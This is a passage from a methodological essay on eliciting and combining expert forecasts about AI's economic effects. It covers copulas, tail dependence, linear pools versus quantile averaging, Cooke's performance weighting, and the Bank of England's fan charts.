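F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

where C is the copula. The expert's quantiles fix each Fᵢ, and C contains only the dependence. A surveyor can therefore keep LEAP's existing forecasts and add dependence to them later.

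Clemen and Reilly recommend the normal copula, the one that underlies the joint bell curve. An analyst can use it in a simulation:

1. Draw one number for each indicator from a joint bell curve with the expert's correlations.
2. Convert each number into a percentile. A draw of 0.67, for instance, is at the 75th percentile.
3. Read off the value at that percentile in the expert's own distribution. For AI-assisted hours in 2030, the 75th percentile of LEAP's median expert is 28%.
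4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the combination of interest occurs.

Asking experts for every pairwise correlation is difficult because there are so many. With n indicators there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five indicators and 45 for ten. LEAP's surveys have only five or six questions each, so adding 45 would make them many times longer.

Experts who judge correlations pair by pair can also contradict themselves. Suppose an expert gives a correlation of 0.8 between AI-assisted hours and productivity, 0.8 between productivity and economic growth, and 0.1 between AI-assisted hours and growth. Each answer is plausible alone, but the three cannot all be true. Hours and growth are both so strongly correlated with productivity that their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. If it were 0.1, and each indicator were measured in standard deviations, the quantity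 "hours − 1.6 × productivity + growth" would have a variance of −0.36, but a variance cannot be negative. A table of correlations that implies a negative variance is not **positive definite**.

Impossible tables aren't rare, even with few quantities. When Clemen and Reilly raised or lowered the correlations among the four quantities in their aircraft example by 0.25 in every combination, five of the 81 resulting tables were impossible. An analyst can move an impossible table to a nearby possible one, but the expert may not agree with the result. Software could instead show her the permitted range before each answer, but Werner and colleagues point out that this makes the questions less intuitive, since her earlier answers restrict the later ones for reasons she can't see.

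### When extremes arrive together

The same correlation can also be consistent with very different beliefs about extremes. The next table compares the normal copula with the Gumbel copula, which ties high values together more closely. The answer to the concordance question is 67% for both. Each figure is the chance that one indicator exceeds the stated level, given that the other does.

| Level that both must exceed | Normal copula | Gumbel copula |
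|---|---|---|
| Median | 67% | 67% |
| 90% quantile | 32% | 46% |
| 99% quantile | 13% | 42% |

As the level rises, the figure falls towards zero under the normal copula, unless the correlation is perfect, but settles at 41% under this Gumbel copula. Statisticians call this lasting connection **tail dependence**. Werner and colleagues criticise the wide use of the normal copula in financial modelling before the 2008 crash, and say the practice is almost certainly still common.

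An expert on AI might have good reason to expect tail dependence between indicators. AI-assisted hours and labour's share of income could change with little connection in ordinary years, but both could change a lot if AI became able to work unattended for weeks. Questions about medians would not reveal this belief, so a surveyor has to ask about extremes separately.

Arbenz and Canestraro, whose work Werner and colleagues describe, break the question into smaller ones for actuaries. The expert lists the events that could make the first quantity extreme. For each event, she judges how likely it is to have happened if the first quantity is extreme, and how likely it would be to make the second extreme too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted hours end 2030 above her 90% quantile. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the reason is reliable unattended AI, in which case she gives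 a 40% chance of a similarly extreme fall in labour's share. She gives a 30% chance that the reason is a government subsidy for AI tools, in which case the chance of such a fall is 5%. The total is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 30%, three times the 10% she would give if the two quantities were unrelated. The actuaries reportedly found the method easy. It relies on the list being complete and on the events not overlapping.

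### Forecasts that share a driver

Experts could instead judge each indicator's correlation with a common cause. If that cause explains all the dependence between indicators, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with it. An expert who gives 0.9 for AI-assisted hours and 0.6 for labour's share therefore implies a correlation of 0.54 between them, ignoring the sign. For ten indicators, she would give ten numbers instead of 45, and the resulting table of correlations would always be mathematically possible.

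She might find it easier still to forecast each indicator under several states of the driver. FRI and its academic partners asked for forecasts of this kind in a survey of economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, then forecast economic outcomes overall and under each scenario. On average, the 69 economists gave a probability of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid.

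| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Rapid progress raises growth and lowers participation, so the forecasts imply a negative correlation between the two. For the 2030 forecasts, treating the medians as averages and the other two scenarios as one gives a rough size for it:

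- If progress isn't rapid, growth must average about 2.4% and participation about 61.3% for the overall forecasts to come out right.
- Rapid progress therefore adds about 0.93 points to growth and takes about 1.98 points off participation.
- The covariance due to the scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.93 × (−1.98), or about −0.22.
- The economists' pooled 80% ranges, 0.73% to 4.56% for growth and 56.9% to 65.16% for participation, correspond to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 3.2 points.
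- Dividing −0.22 by the product of the two gives a correlation of about −0.05.

This correlation is surprisingly weak because the economists thought rapid progress unlikely, and their ranges are wide compared with the shifts it causes. The effect on extremes is larger. Growth above 4.56% and participation below 56.9% each have a 10% chance overall, so the chance of both would be 1% if they were unrelated. Interpolating between the quantiles for rapid progress gives each a chance of roughly 30% in that scenario. If the two are unrelated within each scenario, the chance of both is about 1.7%, and three quarters of it comes from the rapid-progress scenario, which has a probability of only 14%.

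The pooled ranges include disagreement between economists, which may make the correlation look weaker than it is for each of them. FRI has each person's answers, so it could calculate the implied correlation for each economist.

A harder problem is the assumption that the two outcomes are unrelated once the scenario is known. Some economists wrote that a large exodus from work, or social unrest, could hold back growth in a rapid scenario. If so, low participation would go with low growth within that scenario but with high growth across scenarios, and the two effects might cancel out. One more question would settle this: "Suppose progress is rapid and participation falls to your 10% quantile. What growth would you expect?"

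The choice of driver also matters. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and found that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will exist. A second driver, such as how quickly firms adopt AI, might therefore explain much more of the shared movement. Three levels of each driver would give nine combinations, so ten indicators would need 90 sets of quantiles.

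### Has anyone asked directly?

Published forecasts from ESPAI and LEAP mostly cover one milestone or indicator at a time. Karger and colleagues came closer to measuring how outcomes move together, but their respondents forecast each outcome given a scenario and did not judge how one outcome relates to another. It is unclear whether anyone has directly elicited judgments of how AI's effects on work, politics and culture depend on one another.

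Work on catastrophic AI risk has similar difficulties. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that some simpler risk models treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks can represent the dependence through conditional probabilities, but experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers for them. Jackson and colleagues focus on misuse and loss of control and leave out job losses, though they think some of their questions may carry over.

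LEAP could start with a single question. After an expert has given medians for five indicators, FRI could ask how many of the five she thinks will end 2030 above her medians, and have her divide 100% among the answers from none to five. If she thinks the indicators are unrelated, she should give about 3% to none and 3% to all five, with most of the probability on two or three. If she thinks every pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.5, she should give each answer about 17%. The question takes a few minutes and can't produce an impossible table of correlations, and FRI can count the outcome.

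## Combining the forecasts of many experts

If 339 experts each give three quantiles for an indicator in 2030, the surveyor has about a thousand numbers, but most readers want a single forecast. The surveyor can average the experts' distributions in two ways, which can give very different results from the same answers.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

Suppose two experts forecast the percentage of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Both give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but one has a mean of 10% and the other a mean of 30%.

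A **linear pool** averages the probabilities that the experts give to each value. If F₁(x) and F₂(x) are their probabilities that the share will be at or below x, the pooled probability is

F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x).

**Quantile averaging** averages the values that the experts give for each probability. If Q₁(τ) and Q₂(τ) are their quantiles for probability τ, the combined quantile is

Q(τ) = ½Q₁(τ) + ½Q₂(τ).

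In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng call averaging the experts' probabilities "vertical" and averaging their quantiles "horizontal", after the direction in which each method averages the curves on a chart of cumulative probabilities.

The linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' variances, 4, plus the variance of their means, 100, so its standard deviation is √104, or about 10. Quantile averaging takes the average of the experts' quantiles, 10 + 2z and 30 + 2z, where z is the corresponding quantile of a standard bell curve. The average is 20 + 2z, which is the quantile of a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 2.

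| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% |
| Standard deviation | 10.2 points | 2 points |
| 90% range | 7.4% to 32.6% | 16.7% to 23.3% |
| Chance of a share between 15% and 25% | 0.6% | 98.8% |

Quantile averaging puts nearly all the probability in a region that both experts thought very unlikely. That would be a mistake if they held rival theories, for instance about whether AI agents will be able to work unattended by 2030, because one of the theories is probably right. The linear pool gives weight to both.

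Quantile averaging makes more sense when experts share a view of the world and make separate errors in estimating the same quantity, because the errors partly cancel. This is unlikely to be true of the two experts above. If their errors were independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, but the estimates are 20 points apart. At least one expert is far too confident, and quantile averaging carries that overconfidence into the combined forecast.

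When experts are well calibrated, the linear pool is underconfident. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and less sharp than it should be. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two experts each have independent evidence that alone would raise its probability to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together, the evidence raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the linear pool still gives 80%.

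According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), the linear pool becomes more underconfident as the experts' means move apart, so the paper proposes leaving out the experts with the lowest and highest forecasts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) discusses two other adjustments. One narrows or widens each expert's distribution before pooling, which has worked well in weather forecasting, and the other transforms the pooled probabilities afterwards. An analyst needs past outcomes to set the size of either adjustment, and AI panels have few so far.

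### Evidence for each method

*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) compares the two methods on forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of economists. The two averages always have the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. The quantile average also did better on these data, both where the probability average was overconfident and where it was underconfident.

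Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about averaging quantiles, based on 49 studies in which experts answered questions with known answers. At the 5% significance level, a statistical test rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, and the linear pool with equal weights in only two.

The results are compatible if the two groups of experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Cooke's experts often gave ranges that were much too narrow, and disagreement among them widened the linear pool enough to compensate. His test also measures only whether the right proportion of true values falls within each range, so a very wide distribution can pass. The economists forecast familiar quantities with long records, which probably reduced both their disagreement and their overprecision.

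Forecasters of AI indicators have short records and disagree widely, so they seem closer to Cooke's experts. The linear pool is the safer default for them, although its wider distribution helps only when experts miss in different directions. When 14 of the 20 ice-sheet experts set their upper limits too low on the same question, averaging either their probabilities or their quantiles could do little to correct the error.

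### Three ranges for AI-assisted work hours

FRI combines its experts' forecasts with a linear pool. It first fits a curve to each expert's three quantiles, using a Beta distribution for quantities bounded on both sides, such as percentages, and a Gamma distribution for those bounded on one side. It then averages the curves, weighting them so that the panel's mix of professions matches that of the population FRI sampled from.

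Murphy and colleagues report that the pool's standard deviation for AI-assisted work hours grows from 5.7 percentage points in 2025 to 13 in 2027 and 22 in 2030. As in the example above, they divide the variance into the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance in 2025 and 53% in 2030.

Despite that fall, the experts were less certain about 2030. The standard deviation from their own uncertainty grows from about 4.6 points to 16, while that from their disagreement grows from about 3.4 to 15. When experts see the same baseline but expect different growth rates, their forecasts move further apart each year.

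The experts' forecasts for 2030 can be summarised by three different ranges, two of which happen to start at 9%.

| Range | How FRI calculates it | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of medians | Takes each expert's median, then finds the quartiles of those medians | 9% to 30% |
| Median quartiles | Takes the median of the experts' 25% quantiles and the median of their 75% quantiles | 9% to 28% |
| Pooled quartiles | Finds the quartiles of the linear pool | 7.3% to 34.6% |

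The first range measures disagreement among the experts. It would shrink to a point if they all gave the same distribution, however uncertain they were. The second range measures how uncertain a typical expert is. It would shrink to a point if every expert were certain, even if they all gave different numbers and the first range stayed wide.

The pooled range includes both kinds of variation, so it should be used to find the average probability that experts give to an outcome. Under the pooled forecast, there is a 25% chance that the share will exceed 34.6%. Mistaking the median quartiles for the panel's combined forecast would put that threshold at 28%. Murphy and colleagues caution that the pool is not necessarily the most accurate forecast, citing Ranjan and Gneiting's result.

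Disagreement among experts makes up about half of the variance across all LEAP questions that ask for ranges, and 59% for the share of new drug revenue that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2030. Professional background explains little of this disagreement. When FRI compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Changing the mix of professions would therefore have little effect on the combined forecast.

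### From three answers to one curve

ESPAI's analysts fitted a Gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the distributions' probabilities for each year, a method called a linear pool. Adamczewski examined both steps.

A Gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. The analysts chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in probability, which often fitted two points well and missed the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error treats a five-point miss near 50% the same as one near 99%, although the second changes the odds far more. In the worst fits, the point the curve missed badly was always the respondent's 10% or 90% point.

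Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced the Gamma distributions with flexible curves that pass through all three points, but this had little effect on the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of averaging rule affects the combined forecast much more.

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90% that a milestone will arrive by 2060. The mean is about 20% and the median is 2%. For 2200 they give 10%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is about 80% and the median is 98%. One optimist raises the mean above the median for 2060, and one sceptic lowers it below the median for 2200. The ESPAI answers show the same pattern, especially for FAOL. Most respondents gave it a very low probability for 2040 and 2060, but a minority gave high ones. Most thought it nearly certain by 2500,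 but enough doubted it to keep the mean well below the median.

Adamczewski used the median instead. The table compares the earlier method with his combined result for tasks and occupations, which weights the two questions equally.

| Forecast | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
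| Occupations (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

Adamczewski's curve takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations under the earlier method. Much of this apparent agreement comes from taking the median, which ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. He recommends showing these ranges alongside the combined curve.

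He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median of probabilities or of years. This holds with an odd number of experts and steadily rising curves, because the median probability for a given year is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the experts give at least 30% by then. That happens exactly when more than half of their 30% dates, and therefore the median 30% date, fall in or before that year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows this equivalence under certain conditions. It also finds that the median is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and well calibrated, conditions that a panel on AI would find hard to meet.

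Some experts answer "never", so their forecasts cannot be combined by averaging years. Probabilities can be combined with the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean does. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2% and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the 1% forecast drops to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds because many respondents had probabilities of 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined probability zero.

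The mean is more useful than the median for someone planning for the possibility that full automation never happens, because a group of firm doubters lowers it. If 30% of experts give a milestone no chance, the mean probability cannot exceed 70%, while the median can reach 100%.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All of these methods treat experts equally or nearly so. Cooke's **classical model** gives more weight to those who do well on test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes the procedure:

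1. Each expert gives quantiles for the test questions, typically about ten, and for the questions of interest.
2. The analyst scores her **statistical accuracy**, which is how plausible the test results would be if her stated probabilities were right.
3. The analyst scores her **information**, which is how concentrated her distributions are compared with a flat one covering the range of the panel's answers.
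4. Her weight in a linear pool is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

LEAP's three quantiles divide the possible outcomes into four ranges, each of which should contain a quarter of the true values. Write N for the number of test questions, sᵢ for the share of true values that fell in range i, and pᵢ for the share that should have. The analyst calculates

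2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and finds the probability of a result at least that large if the expert is calibrated, using a chi-square distribution. That probability is her statistical accuracy. The table gives it for three invented experts who each answered ten questions.

| True values in the four ranges, lowest to highest | Share inside her 50% ranges | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 60% | 0.94 |
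| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 5, 0, 0, 5 | 0% | 0.003 |

Statistical accuracy can differ between experts by several orders of magnitude, while information typically varies by less than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. In a fictional example from TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Averaging quantiles*, three experts get weights of 0.9%, 41.7% and 57.4%. If the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, often only one or two experts keep any weight.

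Cooke reports results from 58 studies with 615 experts. Weighting experts by performance gave a more statistically accurate combined forecast than weighting them equally in 45 studies, and a more informative one in 56. In 37 studies the information score at least doubled, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. Both methods were nearly always acceptably accurate, with accuracy scores below 0.05 in three studies each, so the main benefit of performance weighting was narrower ranges.

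These comparisons use the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weighting. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, addressed this by setting the weights on some test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. If the methods were equally good, a difference as large as the one they found would arise less than once in a million times. This is strong evidence that the methods differ, but it doesn't show by how much.

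Cooke also tested whether experts differ in skill. He shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between them, and ranked the real panel's average accuracy among the shuffled versions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the differences between experts were just luck, the ranks from the 58 studies should add up to about 29, but they added up to 44.

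### The case for equal weights

Weighting experts equally requires no test questions and has a good record. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes Winkler and Poses's finding that simple averages seem to "work as well as or better than fancier combining methods".

One reason is that ten questions can't measure skill precisely. Cooke writes that they reveal only gross differences. The second expert in the table gave ranges that should have contained five of the ten true values but contained only two, yet her statistical accuracy was 0.28. With 40 questions and the same proportions, it would be about 0.0015. Luck can also give equally good experts very different weights. Statistical accuracy is a p-value, so among perfectly calibrated experts it is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. About one in ten would score below 0.1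 and another one in ten above 0.9, and the second group would receive at least nine times the weight of the first.

Whether performance weights beat equal weights also depends on the score used. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applies five measures of statistical accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies. Performance weights do better than equal weights on four of them, but not on the fifth, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect averages the pinball loss over every quantile.

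Cooke objects that the CRPS lets experts make up for inaccuracy with narrow ranges. Suppose outcomes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, and another spreads his from 0.3 to 0.7. Outcomes fall outside her range 30% of the time and outside his 60% of the time, yet both have an expected penalty of 0.197. An expert who gives the correct distribution has a lower expected penalty, 0.167, so the score still rewards honesty. FRI's pinball loss, which covers three quantiles, involves a similar trade-off, so ranking LEAP's experts by it could give different weights from Cooke's method.

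### Test questions for forecasts of AI

FRI has accuracy scores for 832 of its public participants on 24 questions unrelated to AI. The questions covered events less than six months away, such as the national temperature ranking for May 2025 and Meta's closing share price at the end of that month. Correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their LEAP forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27. More accurate forecasters expected slower adoption of self-driving taxis but more investment in AI. Because these correlations are weak, weighting public participants by general forecasting skill would change their combined forecasts little, and the scores don't show who understands AI.

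Better test questions would use AI indicators whose values will soon be published. One example is the Census Bureau's next figures for AI use in particular industries, which experts can't look up in advance. FRI could also ask about METR's results on models METR has not yet tested, or about investment in countries that few panellists follow. Obscure, recently published statistics would work in a supervised interview, but not in an online survey like LEAP, where experts can search for the answers. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, such as computing power, Cooke advises scoring information on a logarithmic scale.

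Ten such questions would take more than an hour at LEAP's usual pace, so FRI could spread them over several monthly surveys or skip the written reasons. The harder problem is that Cooke's score treats the outcomes as independent, while AI indicators, like ESPAI's narrow tasks, often move together. Ten questions might therefore provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. Spreading them across adoption, investment, electricity and capabilities, and over several years, would reduce the effect of any single surprise on the scores.

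FRI could test longer-range judgment by including questions about change over several years, such as how much an obscure adoption series grew between 2019 and 2024. Experts who understand how quickly firms adopt technology would do better on these questions, but growth before AI agents existed may be a poor guide to growth after them.

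## Fan charts: drawing and eliciting uncertainty about a path

A panel that forecasts an indicator for 2027, 2030 and 2040 produces a distribution for each date. The usual way to show these distributions together is a **fan chart**, which continues the line of past values with bands that widen further into the future. The Bank of England popularized the format through its inflation forecasts. It has used fan charts for thirty years and has publicly debated whether to keep them.

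### How a committee's judgments become bands

Until early 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded area around it. The edges lay one average forecast error above and below the line (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, *The Inflation Report projections*), so inflation should have landed inside the area just over half of the time. Readers often mistook the edges for upper and lower limits, and paid too much attention to small movements of the line. The Bank published its first fan chart in February 1996.

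The Monetary Policy Committee, which has set British interest rates since 1997, took over the forecast and agreed three things with the Bank's staff:

1. The central path, meaning the most likely value at each date. Statisticians call this the mode.
2. The variance. Staff started from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the committee could widen or narrow the result.
3. The skew, measured as the distance between the mean and the mode. For each lopsided risk, staff ran a model with an alternative assumption and multiplied its effect by the probability that the committee gave it. The sum of these products was the skew.

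One lopsided risk came from the windfalls that several British building societies paid out when they became banks in 1997. The Bank of England expected people to spend little of the money in the first year, but thought they were more likely to exceed that forecast than to fall short of it.

A **two-piece normal distribution** turns the three judgments into a curve. It joins halves of two bell curves at the mode, μ, with a spread of σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it:

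f(x) = k × e^(−(x − μ)²/2σ₁²) if x ≤ μ, and

f(x) = k × e^(−(x − μ)²/2σ₂²) if x > μ.

The constant k = 2/((σ₁ + σ₂)√(2π)) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean lies √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁) above the mode, and the variance is σ₁σ₂ + (1 − 2/π)(σ₂ − σ₁)². An analyst who has the committee's variance and skew can solve these two equations for σ₁ and σ₂.

In an invented example, a committee forecasts the share of work hours that AI will assist at the end of 2030. Its most likely value is 15%. It also sees a 20% chance that reliable unattended agents will arrive, which would add 16 points, so the mean is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points higher, at 18.2%. If the committee chooses a standard deviation of 10.1 points, then σ₁ is 8 and σ₂ is 12.

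The Bank's staff drew the first band by moving outwards from the mode in both directions, keeping the two edges at equal heights on the curve, until 10% of the probability lay between them. They shaded that band darkest, then added bands in steps of 10% up to 90%. The remaining 10% lay outside the fan. The table compares bands drawn by this rule with ranges that leave equal probability on either side.

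| Probability inside | Bank's rule | Equal probability on either side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.0% to 16.5% | 16.3% to 18.8% |
| 50% | 9.6% to 23.1% | 11.1% to 24.7% |
| 90% | 1.8% to 34.7% | 2.7% to 35.8% |

The columns differ because 60% of the probability lies above the mode. The edges of the Bank's 50% band are therefore the 20% and 70% quantiles, while LEAP asks for the 25% and 75% quantiles. The median, 17.5%, lies outside the darkest band. The curve also assigns a 2.4% probability to a negative share. A share of hours, unlike inflation, can't be negative, so a committee forecasting a share would need a bounded distribution.

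Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the mode understates average inflation when the risks are on the upside, and drew an alternative chart with ranges like those in the right-hand column. He also noted that choosing the mode implies that all misses are equally bad, however large. Few forecast users think that way, and an electricity planner wouldn't. For AI indicators the median is a better central line, and experts who answer in quantiles have already supplied it.

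### How well the Bank's bands have done

The Bank's early fan charts substantially overstated uncertainty, whereas experts usually give ranges that are too narrow. A likely reason is that the Bank used a ten-year record of forecast errors, and inflation had been much less volatile since 1994 than before. A band based on past errors is accurate only to the extent that future errors resemble them.

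It takes a long time to tell whether forecasters are good at setting such bands. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, tested the charts formally and informally, but warned that with so few of them it was hard to distinguish forecasting ability from luck. The Bank published a new chart every quarter, but eight years of committee forecasts contain only four two-year periods that don't overlap.

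*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, a set of slides from December 2025 by Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, covers a longer record and describes the inflation fans as relatively well calibrated and the GDP growth fans as less so. It also compares the fans with quantile regressions, which estimate each quantile of a future outcome from current data such as credit growth. The regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails.

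The shocks of the early 2020s produced large errors in the Bank of England's forecasts. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that accuracy had worsened to a comparable degree at other central banks, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. These comparisons concern the central forecasts, which can be more accurate than other forecasts even when the bands around them are the wrong width.

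A panel on AI has a much shorter record of past errors to draw on. LEAP began in 2025, so it will not have a ten-year record until 2035, and by then the early errors may have little bearing on the technology being forecast.

### The Bernanke review and what followed

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the request of its governing body. He recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts because of problems with both how they were constructed and how they communicated uncertainty. He accepted past forecast errors as a defensible starting point for the width. But from his interviews, and from watching the Monetary Policy Committee at work in 2023, he concluded that its adjustments to the width and skew had "little or no explicit grounding in data or quantitative analysis". The committee also carried its settings over from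 one forecast to the next, so an old judgment could persist without anyone justifying it again.

He also objected that the committee adjusted each variable's chart without systematically working out what the change implied for the others. Britton and colleagues had described in 1998 how the charts are linked. Stronger demand usually raises both output and inflation, so a risk of stronger demand skews both charts upwards, while a risk of an oil shock skews them in opposite directions. Bernanke thought truly consistent charts would need hundreds of simulations each quarter, which he considered impractical.

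Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed saw little value in the charts, and the media rarely showed them. Such interviews reveal whether professionals use a chart, but they don't test whether an ordinary reader understands one. Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace the charts with the distribution of its past forecast errors, a verbal assessment of the risks and some alternative scenarios.

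In its reply, the Bank of England (2024) agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to communicate with the public, but left open whether scenarios could replace them. Millard, of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, told the news service MNI that scrapping the charts would be easy, since the Bank could publish a central forecast with an assessment of the uncertainty and the direction of the risks. A fan chart is drawn from the same information, so his proposal would remove the chart but keep the judgments that Bernanke distrusted. His greater concern was that scenario analysis should take the charts' place.

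The Bank has since tried several arrangements. According to the broker Pepperstone's *November 2025 BoE Review* (2025), that month's central projection represented the view of a majority of the committee, whereas earlier ones had represented its "best collective judgement". The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained three scenarios and, as Taylor (2026) notes in *Central reservations*, no central forecast. By July the Bank had resumed publishing a central projection, and it described the impact of the energy shock on the economy as uncertain.

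In November 2026 the Bank of England still published fan charts around its central projection, but it based them only on past forecast errors and did not try to show a skew. It also published two scenarios beside them, one with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand. This approach answers Bernanke's complaint about ungrounded adjustments, but it puts no numbers on the lopsided risks. The central projection for inflation at the end of 2027 rose from 2.1% in July to 4.0% in November, and a chart without a skew can't show whether the committee thinks a further rise is more likely than a fall.

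Bernanke's objection to unexplained numbers is less damaging for a panel on AI, because FRI can trace its combined distribution back to each expert's quantiles and written reasons. The Bank's committee could not do this for its bands. Bernanke's objection about consistency applies in full, because experts who forecast indicators one at a time do not forecast how those indicators move together.

### What the bands leave out

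A fan chart gives a range for each date but doesn't show how outcomes at different dates are related. Suppose a chart has a central 50% band at each of two dates. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that the path is inside both bands is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If they are perfectly dependent, so that a path inside the first band is always inside the second, the chance is 50%. The table gives values in between, assuming the two outcomes are jointly normal.

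| What the expert believes | Correlation between the dates | Chance of being inside both 50% bands |
|---|---|---|
| The dates are unrelated | 0 | 25% |
| Each year's surprise is independent and equally large; dates one and two years ahead | 0.71 | 31% |
| Most of the uncertainty is about a lasting growth rate | 0.9 | 39% |
| All of it is about a constant growth rate | 1 | 50% |

All four experts could have drawn identical fans. The difference matters most to someone with a threshold in mind, such as a planner who needs to know whether AI will at any point exceed a certain share of electricity use. The planner can't get the answer from the bands, because the chance that the indicator will be above its 75% line on at least one of the two dates is 25% if its levels on those dates are perfectly dependent and 44% if they are independent.

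Sampled paths supply the missing information. An analyst can rerun the simulation used earlier to connect several indicators, with dates in place of indicators, and join the values from each draw with a line. The share of lines that cross a threshold in a thousand draws estimates the probability of crossing it. The lines spread out like the ribs of a fan if the expert is unsure only of a constant rate, and cross repeatedly if the expert expects independent shocks.

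The analyst needs only one more answer for each pair of neighbouring dates. She could ask, "Suppose the share of AI-assisted hours at the end of 2027 turns out to be at your 75% quantile. What would you then expect for 2030?" For the median LEAP expert, whose quantiles for 2030 are 9%, 18% and 28%, an answer of 18% implies no dependence, 23% implies a correlation of about 0.5, and 28% implies perfect dependence.

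Sampled paths also show disagreement that bands hide. Of the two experts, one expects AI to assist about 10% of work hours and the other about 30%, each give or take 2 points. When their distributions are pooled, the central 10% band runs from 12.6% to 27.4%. A chart that shades this band darkest is therefore darkest where neither expert expects the outcome to be. Britton and colleagues noted that two distinct, nearly equally likely scenarios would call for a distribution with two humps and perhaps a different rule for drawing the bands. Sampled paths would form two bundles without any special rule.

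Bands and paths both leave out risks that the forecasters have assumed away. In 1998 the Bank's charts treated interest rates as fixed and left out any uncertainty about them. Bernanke notes that in February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment on the assumption that the government's furlough scheme would end, although most people expected it to continue. A fan chart for AI-assisted hours that assumes no new restrictions on AI at work should state that assumption in its title.

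### What readers take from the chart

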